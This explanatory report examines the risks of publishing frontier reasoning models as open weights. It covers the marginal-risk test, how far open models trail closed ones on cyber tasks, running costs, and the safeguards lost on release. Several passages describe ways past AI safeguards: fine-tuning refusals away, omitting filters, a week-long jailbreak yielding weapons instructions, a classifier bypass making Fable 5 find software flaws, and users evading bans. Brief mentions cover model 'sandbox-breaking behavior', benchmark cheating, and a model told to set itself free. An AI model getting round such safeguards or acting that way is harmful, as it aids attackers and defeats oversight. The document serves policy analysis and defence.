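# Risks of releasing a frontier-level reasoning model as open weights

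## What open weights and reasoning models are

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights online, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download, run and modify the model. These are called open-weight models. The debate over open weights is mostly about whether companies should publish the weights of reasoning models near the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day.

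### Weights and who controls them

Training sets a model's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes the developer running vast amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical dials, until the model can predict text and then write it. People who use ChatGPT or Claude have no access to these weights. Their questions go to the company's servers, which compute the answers and send them back.

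Running a model requires its weights, some fairly standard software, and enough memory to hold the weights, usually on graphics chips (GPUs). It doesn't require the training data or the training code. The smaller model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 20.9 billion weights and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one has 116.8 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who logs new releases. Holding it would take about twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Most hobbyists couldn't run it at home, but a company, a university or a person willing to rent the machines could.

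Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, so that its weights shift. It can teach a model a law firm's house style, and it can just as well train away the habit of refusing certain requests. It is cheap because somebody else has already paid for the expensive part. OpenAI spent 2.1 million chip-hours on training gpt-oss-120b. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* puts the job of adapting a general model to a special task at a matter of hours on one high-end chip, with methods that adjust only a small number of parameters. (A model the size of Kimi K3 would need a good many chips even for this.)

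People use the word "open" loosely, so it helps to compare the three arrangements. The definitions here follow *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who builds open models.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them |
| Who can see the use | The developer | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy |
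| Who can change the model | The developer; customers only through services it offers | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, who can also study and repeat the training |
| Examples | Claude, the main GPT models | DeepSeek, Kimi, Llama | OLMo, Pythia |

Most of what newspapers call open-source AI belongs in the middle column. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. The missing information matters to a hospital that wants to know what went into its model, but it has much less bearing on how dangerous a release is, since anyone with the weights can already run and change the model.

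The table simplifies in one respect, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and turn some away. But a user who dislikes that can switch hosts or run a private copy. Licences are a weak check too. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, and several other licences forbid certain uses. Lambert remarks that the clauses about displaying the model's name have largely failed and that courts have not tested many of the rest. The threat of a lawsuit presumably would not deter a terrorist.

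### What a reasoning model adds

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts answering immediately. Reasoning models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because DeepSeek explained how it trained the model. *On DeepSeek's r1*, a newsletter essay by Zvi Mowshowitz from the same month, describes the method. DeepSeek began with V3, a model it had already trained on text, and gave it problems to solve. It rewarded correct answers, and it also rewarded the right format, with the working marked off from the answer. It did not grade the working itself, except to check that it stayed in one language. Training then made the kinds of attempt that earned rewards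 more likely. As training went on, the chains of thought grew steadily longer, and the model began to go back over its first approach to a problem, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. An early version's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce the released R1.

Such a model can also use extra computing to give better answers. OpenAI built gpt-oss with three levels of reasoning effort. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school pupils, the larger model scored 50.4% at the low setting, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without any tools. Better scores require longer reasoning, and the smaller model wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) per AIME problem. OpenAI found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of length, so each equal gain in accuracy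 requires multiplying the length by about the same factor. The company that runs a closed model sets the price and limits of this extra computing, while someone who holds the weights can use as much as their hardware allows.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web, run Python code and call any other functions a programmer connects to it, all while it reasons. A model that chooses a step, carries it out and looks at the result before choosing the next is called an agent. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, Moonshot reported that its K2 Thinking model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row with no human help. Agents are also measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the same task. Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla reports that the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 has an even chance of finishing tasks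 that would take such a person about twelve hours, and estimates that open models reach a given task length a little over four months after closed ones.

Reasoning models are a separate worry because they can keep going for hundreds of steps and attempt work that a user may lack the skill to do with facts alone. For example, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. The same persistence that helps a company find and fix a bug can help an attacker find one to exploit. It is less clear how far this carries over to laboratory work, where a person still has to carry out the physical steps.

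### The releases, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and then released no other open language model for six years. One reason, according to *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025), was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. Meta began releasing open models, the Llama series, in 2023.

DeepSeek then released R1, claiming performance comparable to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. Mowshowitz thought R1 was slightly worse but cost roughly a thirtieth as much, and anyone could download it. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about releasing weights. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, though not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025).

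On 18 February 2025, Altman asked X users to vote on whether OpenAI's next open project should be a model at the level of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that still needed GPUs, or the best model the company could fit on a phone. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025) reported that the o3-mini option was ahead with twelve hours left. At the end of March, Altman confirmed that an open-weight reasoning model was coming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first 'open-weights' model since 2019* (2025) quotes his promise of extra safety work, "given that we know this model will be modified post-release".

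OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, after testing whether it could deliberately make the larger one dangerous. The larger model runs on a GPU and the smaller on a good laptop. The larger beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, but OpenAI kept its stronger models closed, so gpt-oss was not quite the open release of a frontier model that critics feared most.

The releases of 2026 come closer to it, and the strongest of them are Chinese. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot then overtook it with Kimi K3, which *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places just behind the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Moonshot offered K3 through its service in mid-July and posted the weights on 27 July. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed on 4 November. Moonshot had excluded cybersecurity data from training to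 limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each release came after a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. By this count, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. The gap has not narrowed steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024. The count leaves out models that the closed labs had built but not yet released.

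### The argument against a frontier release

Opponents argue that publishing the weights of a frontier reasoning model would increase the risk of a catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks or an AI system that people can no longer control. They also argue that the developer could not take the weights back if the danger proved real, and that the release would give rival labs and other countries abilities they would otherwise have had to build.

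A section of Mowshowitz's January 2025 essay on R1 is headed "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Mowshowitz argues that weights stay public once released, and that no known method of safety training survives release because it is trivial to remove. In this account, releasing a model also releases a version that will do whatever its user asks. Mowshowitz also expects that some users will ask for help with terrorism or hacking, that somebody will tell the model to set itself free, if only for fun, and that everyone will come under pressure to hand more and more decisions to AI systems or fall behind those who do.

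The essay also rejects the compromise of publishing only the plain text-trained model and keeping the reasoning version private. Mowshowitz put the extra computing that turned V3 into R1 at perhaps $2 million to $3 million, a rough figure obtained by asking Claude. If that is about right, plenty of people could make the reasoning version themselves. But in *AI 110 Of Course You Know*, that April, Mowshowitz conceded that most of the risk in a reasoning model was already present in the underlying model, which suggests that releasing the reasoning version adds less risk than releasing the underlying model does.

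Mowshowitz told readers not to panic about R1 itself and guessed that the world would probably cope, since the models of the day could not yet do the worst things. His argument depends on how capable the model is. In response to Altman's poll, he wrote that a phone-sized reasoning model seemed "mostly fine" but a frontier-level one "deeply unwise".

Others dispute each part, although for the second they dispute how much it matters. OpenAI accepts that it cannot revoke access to a model after release or add protections to copies already out. On the third part, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told Scientific American that American labs would be making a mistake if they gave up on open weights, because they would lose ground to Chinese models that everyone else can adopt. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta returned to open releases in 2026, objects to the remedy. In Business Standard's *Meta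 launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, he calls it "inherently problematic" to hold that AI is too dangerous for anything except an extreme concentration of power.

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, in Astral Codex Ten, addresses the first part as it applies to an AI takeover. Alexander argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years. If the closed models are safe and the open ones are not, people will have those six months to see the danger coming and prepare, with the help of better AI. The argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. Raschka put it at about two months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, though counting the labs' unreleased models would make it somewhat longer.

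## Why a model near the frontier carries more risk than a smaller one

Anyone who wants to misuse AI can already download a great many models, so the danger of one more release depends on what it adds to them. Researchers call this difference the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this test in 2024, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used it in a report on open weights the same year. "Without it" means that an attacker still has search engines, textbooks, older open-weight models and whatever help they can get from closed models despite the safeguards.

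### What one more model adds

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital networks, and that their chance of success depends on the best model they can run without anyone watching. With the models already online, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so about one succeeds each year. If a developer then publishes a small model that is weaker than the ones the attackers have, they have no reason to use it, and the marginal risk is roughly zero.

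Next, a different developer publishes a model that can plan and carry out most of a break-in by itself, and the chance of success rises to 1 in 20. About fifty attackers a year now succeed, forty-nine of them because of the release. If a rival publishes an equally good model the following week, that release adds almost no further risk, although the rival's model is just as dangerous on its own.

In general, let N be the number of attackers, D the damage from each success, and p(x) the chance of success with a model of ability x. If b is the ability of the best model that people could already download, then publishing a model of ability c adds this much harm a year:

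N × D × [p(max(b, c)) − p(b)]

The result is zero when c is no higher than b, and large when p rises steeply somewhere between b and c. Such a steep rise is a danger threshold. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, but in this simple picture, only a model more capable than any already available for download can be the first to cross one.

The extra harm lasts until somebody else would have published an equally capable model. If that would have taken four months, the forty-nine extra break-ins fall to about sixteen. Sixteen is probably too low, since the hospitals could have spent those four months fixing their systems.

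Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in releasing weights. They recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open model beyond the closed frontier, standard tests for one level with it, and lighter checks for one well below it. They also complain that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with what people already have, and warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

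The same framework cites evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. An attacker who removes a small model's refusals gains little, because the model can do little harm even without them.

Size is only a rough guide to ability, though. A small model with specialised training could outdo much larger general models at one dangerous task. It would also run offline on a laptop, which might appeal to someone who wants to avoid being traced.

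### How far open models trail closed ones

If a company released the weights of a model at the closed frontier today, it would give everyone abilities that open models would otherwise reach some months later. Several groups have tried to measure this lag, generally by counting back to the first closed model with the same score, as Raschka did. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, the same as GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag of a few months can therefore still leave a sizeable difference in ability.

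The most detailed study of a dangerous skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI first gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 normally need someone with ten years of it. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

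AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

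AISI concluded from these results that open models trail by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, compared with the 6 to 10 months its internal tests had shown for open models released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked some hacking skill or because it went off track during a long task. AISI thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

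Other groups have used broader tests or newer models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves, then finds the American model it most resembles. CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. In an earlier assessment, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates its ability on cyber tasks using an Epoch index, and Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports an estimate by NIST.

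| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
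| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, in Reuters | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | About 4 months |

The estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI saw the lag in cyber ability shrink, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. Raschka's November figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is shorter than any in the table. Four months is a reasonable middle guess for general ability, and the lag for cyberattacks is perhaps a little longer.

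One recent test showed no lag between open and closed models. A Security, an Israeli company, built web applications with planted flaws and ran its own system for finding them on seven models, one at a time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, which matched or beat all five closed models. None of the five came from Anthropic, and A Security's system supplied the leads for the models to follow. This is a much narrower job than running a whole attack, but it is quite close to how a competent criminal might use a model, as one part of a system that somebody else designed.

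### The lag as time to prepare

Like Scott Alexander, AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While an ability exists only in closed models, software companies can use those models to find and fix flaws, and developers can block customers who look like attackers. When an open model catches up, attackers get the same ability without the restrictions.

In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had yet recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because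 it sells competing models, but if the figures are right, defenders had about four months between the two models. That may be enough time to patch a browser, but it is not much for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

One of several problems with the estimates of this window is that public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Models may have been trained on the public questions, or their developers may have tuned them to do well on that kind of question.

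CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 41.7% compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI rated it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. This may be partly because the science questions have become too easy to separate the best models.

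Memorised code can inflate cyber scores too. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code played some part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this does not show that open models' true lag is longer. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to its benchmarks, sacrificing more general skill, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, did find K3 well below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

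If benchmarks overstate what open models can do, defenders have more time than the headline figures suggest, but sudden jumps in ability reduce that time. On another Anthropic test of breaking into programs, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of the tasks, while GLM-5.3, which came only two months after GLM-5.2, took full control of the program in 4% of them. Z.ai says that both GLM models have the same base model and, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "every gain comes from post-training". Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had the base from which Z.ai made the more dangerous model. They would have needed a lot of computing power and skill to do the same, but a test of GLM-5.2 could not have shown how much further training could improve it.

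Closed frontier models have advanced further since then. In December, AISI reported on a tougher simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Even so, the difference between generations is large. If an open model makes the same jump, the risk will rise suddenly, without a gradual increase to alert people.

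The labs also hold unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

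Counting unreleased models would lengthen the labs' lead, but it would not give outside defenders more time, because they cannot test their systems against a model they cannot use. If the labs stopped releasing their best models, open models could eventually catch up with the strongest closed models on sale. The lag would then look like zero, and an open release might give people outside the labs their first access to some dangerous ability. So the size of the lag matters less than whether defenders have had access to comparable models, and for how long.

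### Who can run a large model

Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs, which weakens the objection that the largest models are too big for most criminals to run. The memory needed is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight. Developers often store weights at 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte) each, and the loss of quality can be small. CAISI, for instance, ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks.

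The table compares a model the size of Kimi K3 with one of 20 billion weights, about the size of the smaller gpt-oss model. The rent is based on a round figure of $2 an hour for each 80-gigabyte chip, since prices vary a good deal. It covers whole servers because large models run on servers with eight chips each.

| | 20 billion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at 4 bits | 10 GB | 1,400 GB |
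| Memory at 8 bits | 20 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits | 1, or a good laptop | 18 (three servers) |
| 80 GB chips needed at 8 bits | 1 | 35 (five servers) |
| Rent at 4 bits | $2 an hour, or nothing on a laptop | $48 an hour |
| Rent at 8 bits | $2 an hour | $80 an hour |

Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight, so the 4-bit figures apply to it. Long conversations need extra memory, and three servers leave some room for that. At this price, four hours of use costs about $190 and a month of continuous use about $35,000. Buying the machines would cost far more.

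Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing and expertise, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This seems right about fine-tuning. But as they also point out, only one capable team has to remove the safeguards and publish the result, and everyone else can download it. Running the altered copy then takes a rented cluster and some technical skill, which a ransomware gang could easily manage.

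People can also pay a commercial host instead of running their own servers. Hosts share their machines among many customers, so each one pays very little. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also found that on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, but a 100-million-token run should still cost less than $6.

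Hosted models are popular with ordinary customers too. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, were open-weight. Hosts can monitor their customers, so a careful attacker would avoid them, but a careless one may need only one host that does not.

Someone acting on impulse, without technical skill or a few hundred dollars to spare, will find a copy of Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed harder to use than a similarly altered model small enough to run on a laptop. This could prevent some of the harm that a lone, badly organised person might attempt, but it does very little to stop organised criminals and nothing to stop a government.

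### Releasing only the small models

A developer could publish its small models and keep the large ones closed, which would preserve many of the benefits of openness. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations need its weights, because an app or programming interface does not show those calculations. But much of this research uses models small enough to run on a university's own machines. For example, safety researchers outside the companies seem to have made little use of the full-size DeepSeek R1, and more use of an 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from it (trained on its outputs). Small models also serve people who need to keep their data on their own computers or work offline.

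This evidence is fairly weak because it is mostly researchers' impressions of what their colleagues use. Some researchers do work with models of 70 billion weights, and they may move to larger ones as the tools improve. Some behaviour may also appear only in the most capable models, so studies of small ones could miss it. Developers could partly address this by giving vetted researchers access to the weights of larger models, which Tse and colleagues suggest as an alternative to full release. Vetted access would do much less for companies that want to build products on a frontier model without depending on its developer.

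The larger problem is that small models keep improving. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on a single server was ten points below the overall leader in September 2026, and the best that fits on one graphics chip was twenty-three points below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, keeping large models closed delays the spread of a dangerous ability by at most a year, unless developers also hold back the small models that acquire it.

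Kumari describes an Anthropic test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time, twenty minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A company that publishes only small models would still need to test what each one can do.

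## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

The developer of a closed model can check each request, refuse it and record which account sent it. Publishing the weights weakens or removes eight protections.

| Protection | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model learns to decline dangerous requests, and users cannot alter its weights | Anyone can train the refusals away |
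| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs a copy can leave the filters out |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse across many conversations | The developer sees nothing that happens on private copies |
| Banning accounts | The developer cuts off users it catches | Users of private copies have no account |
| Reporting to authorities | The developer passes on what it finds | The developer has little or nothing to pass on |
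| Vetted access | Only approved users get the riskiest abilities | Everyone gets everything the model can do |
| Correcting a flaw | One update reaches every user | Users decide whether to take the corrected version |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches it off | Existing copies keep working |

### Refusals and filters

Training stores refusals in the weights, so they come with every downloaded copy. They don't survive there if somebody wants them gone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and that a developer can only hope to make the job laborious. Progress on that has been poor. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a conference talk, said that the best methods for hardening a finished model withstood a few dozen steps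 of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights, and an ordinary fine-tuning run can easily take more. (Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data holds up better, but a developer has to do it before training.)

Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. About a year later, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* put the number at more than 8,000. Both figures come from searching for the labels that uploaders use, so they miss unlabelled models and probably count some near-identical versions separately. They don't show how many people use these models, or why. Presumably many users want a model that will write violent fiction without refusing. But anyone planning something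 worse can download the same files, and Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version without safeguards.

Some people remove refusals without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

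Filters are even easier to bypass, because they are not part of the model. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A developer could publish its classifiers with the weights, which would help a company that wants to run the model responsibly, but anyone else could choose not to install them.

### Monitoring, bans and reports

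Many dangerous requests look harmless on their own, so a developer may need to see who is asking and what else they have asked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld their names and does not claim that they intended harm, as CBS News also reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

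One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI labs affected.

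The bans inconvenienced these people but did not stop them. The platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would probably refuse. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results.

The safeguards did more in a second case, where a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of its weakest. When Anthropic retired one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, the researcher had to move to the other, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models' help was mainly clerical. A researcher with the weights of a frontier model would have no reason to use a weaker one.

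If the researchers had run the model in these cases on their own machines, its developer would have known nothing about them. Anthropic ran into this limit in Mali, where a consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it runs on local models.

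Anthropic reports that it also banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is a small number for a service of its size. It includes only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it is not much use for estimating how many it missed.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos for defensive security or medical research.

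Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Fable's classifiers block most biology research and tasks such as writing attack code. An older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Business customers outside the vetting programme can use Mythos inside a tool that scans code for flaws.

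Anthropic can also adjust which requests its classifiers block. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that turns out to be wrong, Anthropic can tighten them again.

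If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, it would also be publishing Mythos 5.2, because the two differ only in safeguards that a user could remove. It could instead give the weights only to vetted organisations, but then it would have to trust every one of them to keep the files secure.

Vetting users matters most where a classifier can't distinguish good purposes from bad ones. In two more of the biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign or catalogue toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. By design, the classifier allowed most of this work. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

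### Correcting a flaw and withdrawing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have taken back and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

The developer of an open model can still publish a corrected version. Honest users will often switch to it, as will many hosting companies, but someone who wants to use the flaw can keep the old copy. Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to drop its restrictions and produce instructions for weapons. It alerted Moonshot and had heard nothing back when CBS News reported the story. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem on its own service that day, the copies on other people's machines would not have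 changed.

Withdrawing a model is a blunter measure, which Anthropic had to take in June 2026. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile users would get round the safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

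The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

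Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from a series whose weights Moonshot publishes. Even if that ability was dangerous, nobody could switch off every copy of an open model the way the government cut off access to Fable 5.

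The episode also shows why some customers prefer open weights. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. Nobody can cut off a company's access to a copy it runs itself. For the same reason, a developer that publishes weights can't cut off dangerous users.

### What a licence can and cannot do

A developer that can't control the copies technically might try to control them through a licence, but Kimi K3's licence shows how little this does to prevent misuse. TechInformed reports that it permits use, modification and distribution, and that neither its agreement for large hosts nor its branding rule applies to internal use, meaning use that doesn't make the software, its outputs or its abilities available to other people. A gang running K3 on rented servers for its own attacks would seem to be exempt from both conditions.

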